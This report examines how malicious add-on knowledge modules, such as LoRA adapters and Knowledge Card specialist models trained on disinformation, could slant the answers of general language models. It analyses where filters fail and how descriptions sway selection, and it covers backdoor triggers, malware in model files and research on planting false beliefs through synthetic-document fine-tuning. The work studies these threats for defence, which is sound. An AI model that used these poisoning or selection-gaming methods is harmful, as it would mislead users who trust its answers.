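# Malicious knowledge modules: how specialist language models trained on disinformation could mislead users of general models

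## What is an add-on knowledge module, and what would make one malicious?

A knowledge module is a small add-on that gives a large language model knowledge it lacks, such as the contents of a medical library or the results of a recent election. One person trains and publishes the module, and strangers load it into their own systems. A module is malicious when its maker trains it on false or slanted material and presents it as ordinary knowledge of its field, so that other people's models repeat its claims to their users.

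### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It computes each prediction from the preceding text using its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, step by step, until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. What the model can tell a user about history or medicine is spread across the weights, and nobody can simply read the facts from the numbers.

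Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on a narrower body of text. It starts from the finished weights and shifts them, which is how a general model becomes good at, say, contract law. With big models this was awkward, because every fine-tuned version was a complete new copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, got round the problem with a method called low-rank adaptation. They froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. For a single matrix the calculation becomes

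$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers entering that part of the model and $h$ is the list leaving it. $W_0$ is the original matrix, which stays frozen. $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices that training changes, $r$ (the rank) is their smaller dimension, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. $B$ starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before the correction was added.

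A 12,288-by-12,288 matrix, a size found in OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. Hu and colleagues also left many of GPT-3's matrices uncorrected, and the file they stored for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

A file of weight changes like this is called an adapter, and LoRA is the most common kind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* that the adapter for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, is about 10 MB, while the full model is 14 GB. Users can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on and off, or permanently add the weight changes to the original matrices. If they add the changes, the model stays the same size and nothing in it marks which part came from the adapter.

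People exchange these files on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download models. The best known, Hugging Face (2026), reported 13 million users and more than two million public models in its spring survey. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, a February 2026 study, found hundreds of thousands of LoRAs there. An upload usually comes with a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model in their own words.

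### Three ways a module reaches the answer

A module can work by writing text that the general model reads. *Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that does this with small specialist models called knowledge cards. A card writes a paragraph of background on the user's question, the software puts that paragraph in front of the question, and the general model answers with both in view. The general model's weights never change, so the method works even with commercial models that outsiders can reach only over the internet. A card can have any size or design because it passes on only text.

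An adapter modifies the general model's weights, which changes its calculations without leaving a paragraph that someone could read afterwards. The user must have the model's weights, and the adapter must match that exact model, which it often doesn't. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 adapters from Hugging Face searches for two model families and found that only six would have worked on the base model the auditors had chosen from each family. Most of the others failed because they didn't match that base model, including some that work well on a sister version.

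The remaining route is through a router, a component that decides which of several models should answer a query. If it picks the specialist, the specialist writes the whole reply. A router may choose based on little more than a description of each model. In the simplest version in *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a short, user-supplied description of each available model and chooses the one that seems to fit.

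These routes can look the same to the user, who sees a single answer in a chat window, but they differ greatly for anyone trying to trace a bad answer. An operator can save the paragraph a knowledge card generated or log which model a router selected, but an adapter leaves no such record. Some systems also combine the routes by putting the router inside the model, where it selects between specialist parts token by token.

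### Why people share modules

One reason to add a card to a general model is to supply recent facts. The model's training data doesn't cover events after a certain date, and retraining is expensive. Feng, Shi and colleagues trained one card on news of the 2022 US midterm elections and used it to update a general model more than a hundred times the card's size.

Cost is another factor. The cards took between seven hours and ten days to train on a cluster of 16 graphics processors, which a university group can afford. Adapters are cheaper still, and standard tools now make them easy to set up. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that switching on LoRA, one type of adapter, takes two extra commands in a common open-source library.

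Hospitals and banks hold text that would improve a model, but privacy law or commercial interest keeps it on their own machines. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* for this situation at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Each data owner takes a copy of a shared public model, trains an additional part, called an expert, on its private text, and gives back only the expert. Whoever assembles the final model can include an expert or leave it out without retraining. In a test with seven collections that stood in for closed data, the combined model improved on the public one by 41% on average across 31 tasks.

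Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how researchers on a Danish national project have since rebuilt FlexOlmo with most of the experts shrunk to low-rank adapters. Their best version beat full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. The project's end goal is for users to download only the languages and subjects they need and run the result on their own hardware.

MoCo is a software library that collects 26 methods for making several models work together, including Knowledge Card and a method for combining LoRAs. Collaboration beat the single models in 61% of the combinations of models and test sets that were tried. MoCo remains a research tool and the Danish system came out of a university group, but people already share adapters and fine-tuned copies in bulk.

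FlexOlmo is attractive because only the owner sees the training data, but that privacy would also appeal to a contributor with something to hide.

### The threat as its authors first put it

Feng, Shi and colleagues warned of this danger, without testing it, in the ethics statement of the Knowledge Card paper. They wrote that because cards can change what a general model tells people, someone with an agenda could submit "malicious knowledge cards trained on disinformation, hyperpartisan content, propaganda, and more" and pass them off as harmless subject knowledge. They hoped that technical research on manipulated language models and model hubs' existing rules for uploads would help.

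Slanted training text alone does not make a module malicious. The 25 cards trained for the same paper include some built from political news, Reddit posts and Twitter, and those are not attacks. The warning applies to modules with false labels. The label is a short description supplied by the contributor, such as "biomedical literature", and in one mode the software uses these descriptions to decide which card to consult. A false description can mislead the person who installs the card and then cause the software to select it wrongly.

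*Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Knowledge Card paper, defines a malicious model as one that someone has deliberately engineered to give wrong, misleading or unsafe responses. It lists biased models that push a political agenda among the threats. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Hyperpartisan content, meaning strongly one-sided political material, can mislead by selection and framing even when every sentence in it is true, so a definition limited to wrong answers would miss it.

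### What the attacker wants, has and lacks

The attacker wants people who never chose a slanted source to get slanted answers on some subject from a model they otherwise trust. For that to happen, the module must be good at its advertised job. Liu and colleagues argue that tampered adapters spread because they are useful, so an attacker has every reason to keep them useful. If a module on European history were poor, nobody would use it, and its slanted account of the war in Ukraine would reach no one.

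The attacker needs only a public base model, a body of text, some rented computing time and a hub account. Liu and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the attacker downloads someone else's popular adapter, trains it a little further and uploads the altered version like any other user. The attacker also writes the model card.

After uploading the module, the attacker cannot choose the questions, see the conversations, or access the general model or any filter the operator has placed between the module and the answer. A module on vaccines does not influence a conversation about tax unless its effects spread beyond its topic.

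Above all, somebody has to download the module. Hugging Face reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 total downloads, and that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) puts the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads much higher, at 85.6%. The two counts almost certainly cover different sets of models, but by either count, a new upload from an unknown account starts with almost no audience.

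Downloads may be somewhat less concentrated among adapters. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) counted a month of downloads for public adapters of seven popular base models in November 2026. The top 1% of adapters received 30% of downloads, and the top 10% received 51%. But the same paper cites an older snapshot of about 156,000 adapter repositories in which the top 10% received 94%, so the lower concentration may depend on which adapters are counted and over what period.

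Low download counts limit harm to the public at large more than harm to any particular group. Hugging Face notes that communities around one language or subject keep reusing models with modest download counts, and a malicious module needs only forty downloads to reach forty local newsrooms. Users have also grown used to downloading models from strangers. By Hugging Face's figures, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

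### Three cases that need separate treatment

Someone who fine-tunes a model on one party's newspapers and publishes it under that party's name has made an openly labelled partisan model. Whoever loads it knows what they are getting, as the buyer of a party newspaper does, and a researcher studying political language may have good reason to want one. But the label can easily get lost when others repackage the model, so people may use it without knowing it is partisan. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models, and reports that models with disclosed training data make up a falling share of downloads.

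If the same person publishes the same model as "European current affairs", it becomes a disguised module with an always-on slant, which is the case the ethics statement describes. The slant does not depend on a hidden trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject will see it. They may not recognise it, though, because people tend to install modules on subjects they do not know well.

A module with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains a particular trigger. Liu and colleagues imagine a medical adapter that answers health questions well but names a certain drug company whenever one specific symptom appears. A tester who doesn't mention that symptom would not see the backdoor.

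Whether a behaviour is a backdoor or an always-on slant can depend on the module's subject. In one of their attacks, Liu and colleagues made Joe Biden's name trigger a negative answer. They put this behaviour in a coding assistant, where it is a backdoor because few people would test a coding assistant by asking about Biden. In a module on American politics, the same behaviour would be a slant, because it would turn up within minutes.

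### Malware and planted web pages

Malware in model files is a related threat that often shares headlines with malicious knowledge modules. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider remote control of the computer, after the weights at the end of the file. It later altered the file's chat template, the text that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the trojan. This kind of attack targets the computer, and a scanner can find it because the file should not contain executable code. A slanted module needs no such code, and its weights look like any other weights, so it can carry propaganda and still pass every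 malware scan.

Malicious modules also resemble planted web pages. Many chat systems search the web before they answer, so someone can publish false articles in the hope that these systems will use them. The effect on the reader may be much the same, and in a system like Knowledge Card, text from a search engine can enter the prompt at the same place as text from a card. But a suspicious user can open a web page, see who published it and compare it with others, whereas a knowledge card writes a new paragraph for each question, so there is no source page to check. Someone acting in good faith can also train a module on disinformation by accident, if the text they collect from the web includes planted pages.

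## How does a module's text get into the general model's answer?

In the Knowledge Card system, a card's text must pass several automatic filters before the general model reads it. Feng and colleagues published the formula and settings for each filter, so anyone can work out what kind of slanted text it would stop. Text can reach the general model by two routes. In the bottom-up route, every card writes about every question and the software keeps the best texts. In the top-down route, the general model decides whether it needs help, and if it does, a single card writes.

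### From one question to five texts

All 25 cards began as copies of OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights. Feng and colleagues trained each copy further on one collection, such as biomedical papers, legal contracts or Wikipedia, using ordinary next-token prediction. This training makes a card more likely to produce text like that in its collection, whether or not the collection is accurate.

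In the bottom-up route each card writes three background texts on the user's question, which makes 75 with every card loaded. Most will miss the subject, since a card trained on film reviews has little to offer on kidney disease. The relevance selector cuts the pile to five. A separate model turns the question $q$ and each text $d$ into long lists of numbers, written $\mathrm{enc}(q)$ and $\mathrm{enc}(d)$, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software then computes how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

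$$\mathrm{sim}(d,q)=\frac{\mathrm{enc}(d)\cdot\mathrm{enc}(q)}{\lVert\mathrm{enc}(d)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{enc}(q)\rVert}$$

The five texts with the highest similarity are kept. This filters out a card's text about immigration when the user asked about kidney disease. It doesn't filter out false text about kidney disease, because a claim and its denial use nearly the same words and usually get similar scores.

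One card can also take several of the five places. Feng and colleagues generated texts with low randomness, and they found that generating more texts per card made little difference because a card's texts were very similar. If one of a card's three texts is close to the question, the other two probably are as well.

Next, the pruning selector, an off-the-shelf summarising model, shortens each text so that several fit into the prompt (everything the general model reads before it answers). Summarising might remove some loaded adjectives, but it might equally remove the qualifications that kept a claim accurate. A decent summary also keeps the main claim, which is what an attacker cares about.

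### The factuality score

The factuality selector is the only part of the system that compares a text with anything outside it. It gives each text the average of two scores between 0 and 1:

$$s_d=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_d^{\mathrm{sum}}+s_d^{\mathrm{fact}}\right),\qquad s_d^{\mathrm{fact}}=\max_i\ \text{fact-check}(d\mid t_i)$$

The first score, $s_d^{\mathrm{sum}}$, measures how faithfully the shortened text represents the longer original. To compute the second, the software retrieves several documents $t_1, t_2, \dots$ from Wikipedia and runs a fact-checking model that rates how well each one supports the text. The second score is the highest of these ratings.

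If a card invents a fact about a well-documented subject, such as the wrong winner of a famous battle, no article will support it and $s_d^{\mathrm{fact}}$ should be close to 0. But this score is averaged with the summary score, so a false text with a perfectly faithful summary still scores $(1+0)/2=0.5$, the same as a true text with strong support of 0.9 and a clumsy summary rated 0.1. The factuality score also uses only the best-supporting document, so four articles that contradict the text don't lower its score if a fifth supports it.

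Feng and colleagues admit that the selector favours established knowledge and subjects with many Wikipedia entries. Text about recent events may score low only because the reference source does not cover them yet. This matters because much disinformation concerns breaking news, local politics or small countries. On those subjects, a true text may have no more support in the reference source than a false one, in which case the score cannot distinguish them.

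### A draw among the best-scoring texts

Because of this weakness, the authors chose not to keep simply the texts with the highest scores. The software makes a shortlist of the top $k$ texts and draws from it at random, with higher scores getting better odds. The chance of drawing text $i$ from the shortlist is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}e^{s_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the constant 2.718. Suppose the shortlist holds three texts and the software draws one.

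| Text | Score | Weight $e^{s}$ | Chance | Score if all three lose 0.70 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.46 | 36% | 0.20 | 36% |
| B | 0.80 | 2.23 | 33% | 0.10 | 33% |
| C | 0.75 | 2.12 | 31% | 0.05 | 31% |

Text C has the lowest score but is still chosen about 31% of the time, close to the 33% it would get if the scores didn't matter. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the weights run from $e^0=1$ to $e^1=2.718$, and no text can be more than about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another.

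The right-hand columns show a more serious problem. Lowering every score by 0.70 doesn't change the chances, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The system also has no minimum score, so three texts with almost no support from Wikipedia go through the draw just as three well-supported ones would.

The shortlist removes texts with very low scores only when there are enough better texts, although Feng and colleagues write that it strictly removes them. In their published settings, five texts reach this stage and three are drawn for the prompt. The shortlist must be longer than the number drawn, so it holds four or five texts and excludes at most one because of its rank. If it holds all five, and the software never draws the same text twice, a text scoring 0 alongside four perfect ones would still reach the prompt about three times in ten. On the same assumption, if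 one card supplied three of the five texts, at least one of them is certain to reach the prompt.

Still, the factuality selector helps catch ordinary mistakes. On a misinformation-detection test, removing it hurt performance more than removing either of the other two selectors. The cards in that test sometimes wrote nonsense, but nobody was trying to mislead users or get past the filter.

The software puts the chosen texts after the word "Knowledge:" and before the question. The example prompts don't show which card generated which passage, so the general model receives the passages without source names.

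### Texts in which every sentence is true

A text on a vaccine could list every serious reaction on record and leave out how rare each one was. A search would probably find an article supporting each sentence, and the text would score well. The fact-checking model compares the reference article with what the text states, so omissions don't affect the score.

Better fact-checking of this kind would not solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, acknowledges a limit of these methods: a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets out a standard under which missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict between true and false. That rule is sensible for a system that must return one of two verdicts, but the vaccine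 text would pass, because added context would not change the fact that the reactions happened.

A current language model might perhaps spot some of the slant instead. *RCMN* (2026) tested how well models understand misleading public messages. Given a claim and a little context, models could often recover what a reader would conclude, how emotional the message was and what its author intended. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it misled by omission. A filter built on such a model might flag an angry text about vaccines, but a calm and selective one would be harder to catch.

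### The route where the general model asks for help

In the top-down route, the software first prompts the general model with "Do you need more information? (Yes or No)". A few worked examples show the model when to output "Yes". If it outputs "No", it answers without using any card, which gives some protection on subjects where the general model is confident. A slanted card is most likely to influence answers about recent or obscure subjects.

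The general model's yes-or-no answer to this question is not very stable. Feng and colleagues tried three phrasings and got mixed replies in 20.1% of cases. Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, called a tool (a program it can use for help) on 45% to 92% of graph problems, depending on which of three wordings described the tool. Knowledge Card is safer in this respect, because the general model says yes or no before it sees any card's description.

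If the model answers yes, the software can pick a card in two ways. With automatic selection, it prompts the general model to name the kind of information needed, then picks the card whose description is closest in meaning to the reply. With explicit selection, it gives the general model a list of the descriptions and prompts it to select one. Both methods rely on the contributor's own description of the card, without checking its training data or previous output.

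A new card would have to compete with existing cards to be selected. Feng and colleagues tracked automatic selection on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. For most subjects, it mainly chose the Wikipedia card or a card built from YAGO, an encyclopaedic database. For a few, including jurisprudence and high-school US history, no card clearly fitted and the choices were more spread out. A new card would have a better chance of being selected for subjects like these.

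Once the software has picked a card, that card generates several texts and the factuality selector keeps the highest-scoring one. If the card is slanted throughout, the selector has only slanted texts to choose from. It will keep the one Wikipedia supports best, which may well be the subtlest, and without a minimum score one text always reaches the general model. Operators still have a good reason to use explicit selection, because with cards that weren't slanted it scored 72.8% on MMLU, against 70.7% when every card generated text.

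### How much does the description matter?

Tool selection is a close parallel, because the model usually sees only the developer's description of a tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and edited the description of one, testing both orders because being listed first also makes a tool more likely to be chosen. Adding one sentence, which said that the tool was the most effective for the job and that the model should call it whenever possible, raised its use to more than seven times that of the unedited tool with both GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven.

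*BiasBusters* (2025), by contrast, found that promotional wording had little consistent influence when models chose between tools that do the same job, and that the main cue was the meaning of the description. The results on promotional wording may differ because Faghih and colleagues added blatantly promotional sentences to otherwise identical tools, while the *BiasBusters* result appears to come from correlations across tools that differed in many ways at once.

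In the most recent experiment, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) varied one feature at a time and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Descriptions that explained more led models to choose a tool clearly more often in 21 of 30 comparisons and clearly less often in none. The layout of a tool's input fields had the strongest effects, but knowledge cards have no equivalent because they take only a question. Position mattered a lot when little else distinguished the tools. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, each of the five models chose the first one listed at least 92% of the time.

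But when a request included something that only one tool could do, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it was listed second. This suggests that the maker of a malicious card doesn't need to boast, and would do better to claim a subject that no other card covers, in a plain description that sounds like what people ask about.

### What the midterm election test shows

The best evidence that a card can change answers comes from a test with true news, using the card trained on coverage of the 2022 US midterm elections. Feng and colleagues asked the general model who had won each of 510 races. The model was Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights whose training data ended before the elections. It had to name the winner in the open-ended version of the test, and choose from two or four candidates in the other two versions.

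| | Names the winner | Correct in 88 races where the incumbent was not re-elected | Picks from two | Picks from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 55.1% | 1 | 90.9% | 60.8% |
| Bottom-up | 83.6% | 63 | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| Top-down, automatic selection | 87.5% | 77 | 89.5% | 63.0% |
| Top-down, explicit selection | 75.3% | 42 | 91.9% | 67.6% |

Without the card, Codex tended to name the sitting politician, which was wrong in the 88 races where the incumbent didn't return. Asked about the Pennsylvania Senate race, it named Bob Casey without the card and the actual winner, John Fetterman, with it. Codex also scored higher with the card than the 52.1% it scored with a search engine working from the same articles.

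So Codex's answers about these elections depended largely on one small card. Codex had no record of the results to compare with the card's text, only a guess based on who held the seat. It would have had no more basis for rejecting an invented result than a real one. The worked examples in its prompt also demonstrated answering from the text under "Knowledge:".

In the two-candidate test, the supplied texts did some harm even though nobody had planted anything false in them. In the bottom-up route, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 81.6% after Codex read the texts, so at least nine questions in every hundred went from right to wrong. For Indiana's second district, Codex alone wrongly named Jackie Walorski, and with the card it wrongly named Jim Banks.

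None of this proves that a card full of false results would do equally well. Once Wikipedia had reported the real results, a text naming the wrong winner should get less support than one naming the right winner. This could hurt a false card in the bottom-up route if an honest card covered the same election, but it would hardly matter in the top-down route, where the false texts would compete only with each other. The test is also weak evidence about claims that the general model already has good reason to reject. A text can more easily change the model's guess about who will hold a Senate seat than override its knowledge of who won the Second World War.

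### Do current models believe the text in front of them?

Codex is long out of date, but newer models are no harder to fool by default, at least on simple facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98 to 99% of the time. How famous the subject of the question was made almost no difference for these three models. Knowledge Card's bottom-up route also puts the supplied text before the question, while its top-down route puts the text after it.

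The models were less likely to adopt the false claim if they had already answered. When GPT-5.5 gave its own answer first and then saw the false sentence as a new source that disagreed, it changed its answer for 95% of obscure facts and 71% of famous ones. Claude's figures were almost the same, but Gemini changed its answer nearly every time. This effect doesn't apply in Knowledge Card, because the general model always receives the text before it answers.

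Models can be less likely to accept a document's claims when the subject is more serious than film trivia. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models report a document's claims as written. Claude Sonnet did not do this for about one in three official-sounding documents that asserted a conflicting claim. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model faithfully reported only 10.3% of the opposing claims, often treating the source as a parody or a thought experiment. This behavior would make some propaganda less effective, but it would also weaken some honest modules, because the model treated correct but surprising claims the same way.

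Of the factors Jeripity Venkata measured, the prompt's instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%. The two open models in the test followed it much more often, Llama 4 Maverick 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

A plausible passage can weaken this protection. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also told models to rely on their own knowledge, but gave them longer passages. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its own knowledge, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when an implausible one did. The plausible passages came from datasets in which real sources disagree, so the model was not always wrong to change its answer. But a knowledge card writes a paragraph in the style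 of its field, which is closer to these passages than to a single sentence naming the wrong director.

Polished writing can itself make a model more likely to believe a false claim. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), first alone and then with invented supporting evidence. One model drafted the evidence, and further rounds of rewriting removed whatever clashed with well-known facts. Belief scores rose by 93% on average when the evidence was added. GPT-5's score rose from 1.19 to 2.86 on blatant falsehoods, and from 1.94 to 3.91 on claims that slightly twisted a true story or left out key context. OPT-1.3B could hardly produce writing of that quality, but a card can be a model of any size.

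The number of texts also matters. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, followed the supplied text 49% of the time after one contrary passage and 74% after eight. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organisations, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. They generally favoured a government source over a social media user, but showing the social media user's table twice reversed that preference in every model. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Knowledge Card's bottom-up route can produce such repetition by accident, since one card may place two or three nearly identical texts in the same prompt.

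People install a module because the general model lacks its knowledge, so telling the model to trust its own knowledge also defeats much of the module's purpose. Lou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage on 46% of easy questions and 64% of hard ones. For very recent events, the nearest current comparison is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), although it tested false claims in the user's question, not in a module's text. Four leading models answered ordinary questions about recent news with 88 to 96% accuracy. When the question contained a false detail, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%, barely better than guessing among the six options.

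## Can training make a model hold false claims convincingly?

A model can learn to repeat a false claim without using it in other tasks. Suppose someone trains a model on the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. If the training has only a shallow effect, the model answers 450°F when asked for the temperature but still uses 350°F when it writes a program for a smart oven. If the effect is deeper, the model also uses 450°F in the program and when it estimates what a bakery spends on oven maintenance.

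People often ask a model for a summary, a lesson plan or advice without asking about the false claim it was trained on. Disinformation does much more damage if it also shapes those answers.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured "belief depth", which is how closely a claim implanted by such training behaves like something the model learned in its original training. The term leaves open whether a model believes anything in the human sense. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

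### Twenty-four false claims, planted in three ways

In most of the tests, Slocum and colleagues planted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims by how plausible each should be to the model. The cutoff in the table is the date the model's training data ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
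| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with causes and consequences. They then compared three ways of getting this story into the model.

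Prompting puts the false claim in the model's context and leaves its weights unchanged. Another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. Direct weight editing changes a small, chosen set of weights to replace one association with another. PoisonGPT's single edited fact came from this kind of change. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of machine-written news articles, textbook passages and papers that present the claim as true.

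Direct editing did badly on almost everything. It often planted one detail of a story without the rest, perhaps because the method suits short swaps, such as replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France. It may do better in other conditions. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) accepts that edited facts usually generalise poorly, but reports unexpected generalisation when the researchers applied older editing methods to recent models and used those models as ordinary chatbots.

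### Claims that turn up in other answers

One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, a discovery credited to an invented Dr Elena Marconi. The researchers asked each version of the model whether a finance degree should require psychology courses. The question didn't mention Fibonacci, but the fine-tuned model recommended the courses and cited Marconi's research. The prompted model did the same, while the edited model weighed both sides and didn't mention the claim.

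Results for the other claims were similar. Both prompted and fine-tuned models used the claims in programming tasks, advice and rough estimates, though less reliably when a claim was blatantly false.

How convincingly a model held a false claim depended a lot on the variety of its training documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different kinds were included. More variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how much the model used the claim when answering indirect ones. A model trained on paraphrases of a single text came closer to just repeating the claim.

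The number of documents also mattered. Models usually began to hold a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed more. A few fake articles in a module's training data would therefore probably not be enough. But an outlet that retold the same story thirty times a day would publish more than 10,000 articles within a year, and a language model can write them much faster. Generating 40,000 documents cost the researchers about $80.

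### What happens when someone objects

Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. The fine-tuned model still replied that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model gave the real result instead of the planted story. When the researchers showed the fine-tuned model a passage containing the false result and asked what was wrong with it, the model objected only to a detail and repeated that the amendment had passed.

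In another test, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns arguing against the planted claim. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly stuck to it and often defended it with details from the invented story. The challenge was mild, at least in the Kansas exchange that the paper prints. Claude questioned the story's logic, asking how such a narrow win could change the law so quickly, but never stated the real result.

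Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and true versions in no more than about 10% of cases. With the more plausible claims, the few switches tended to go from true to false. These models are well behind today's best, and later training may make models better at checking what they have learned. But greater ability hasn't helped so far. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, took up the false claims especially well.

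Contrary documents were much better than argument at getting the fine-tuned models to drop false claims. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true events, the models largely gave up many of the planted claims. But a search result with the false account moved the original model, before fine-tuning, about as far toward those claims. This fits the experiments on false passages in the previous section, where models tended to follow whatever text they had just read. Adding web search to a suspect module therefore gives an operator some protection from the module, but also more exposure to planted web pages.

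### What the model's internal activity shows

A model trained on a false claim might act as if the claim were true while still processing it as false. Researchers check for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence. If the probe learns to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, they can use it to classify the planted claim.

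After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. The prompted models passed this test even though they gave up the claims under pressure, so the probe can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test, planting 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training new probes to pick out the false ones. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five events before it. A successful catch doesn't prove that the model represents the claim as false, since the probe may have picked up a quirk of the synthetic training documents, which used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. Training of this kind also leaves other traces, and *Narrow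 Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that ways of reducing them also affected how well the model learned the false claim.

### Which falsehoods take hold

Models trained on blatant falsehoods did not hold them consistently. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to check a text that stated it. A module that denied the Holocaust or claimed the Earth was flat would probably have the same weakness. Models were much more consistent about plausible falsehoods, such as those about a vote, a drug approval or a collapsed coalition, which are much closer to everyday disinformation.

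Some of the apparent success with events after the cutoff came from claims the model was already inclined to accept. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the false versions, in which things went as expected, seemed likely even to the untrained model. That model also declined to answer about half of the questions about these events, and the scores count only the answers it gave. An attacker writing about recent events would also benefit from the model's inclination to accept likely claims.

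Warnings in the training text gave little protection. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying its content was false, and in one version listed the false parts. The notices made the training less effective only for blatantly false claims. Someone who trains a module on an archive of labelled fake news, perhaps for research, could end up with a module that presents the more plausible stories as true. Fact-checking articles may be safer, since they argue against a claim throughout, but the study didn't test them.

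The results were also almost the same whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none. The researchers trained the model only in English, but it gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

### Does this apply to a small module?

The answer is largely yes for adapters, because Slocum and colleagues made their changes with LoRA adapters. Even an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, could plant a claim, although it needed far more training. The researchers also planted six of the claims in models with one billion to 72 billion weights. The small models adopted the claims, and the larger ones held them at least as firmly.

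Knowledge cards are a different case, because the general model only receives a card's output as text in its prompt. Like the prompted model in these experiments, it will use the false claim in related answers but is more likely to drop it if the user objects, at least when it has learned the real facts. The card has to produce a convincing paragraph on questions its training text never covered, but it doesn't have to defend that paragraph to the user, so its ability to apply a claim in new contexts matters more than its resistance to challenge.

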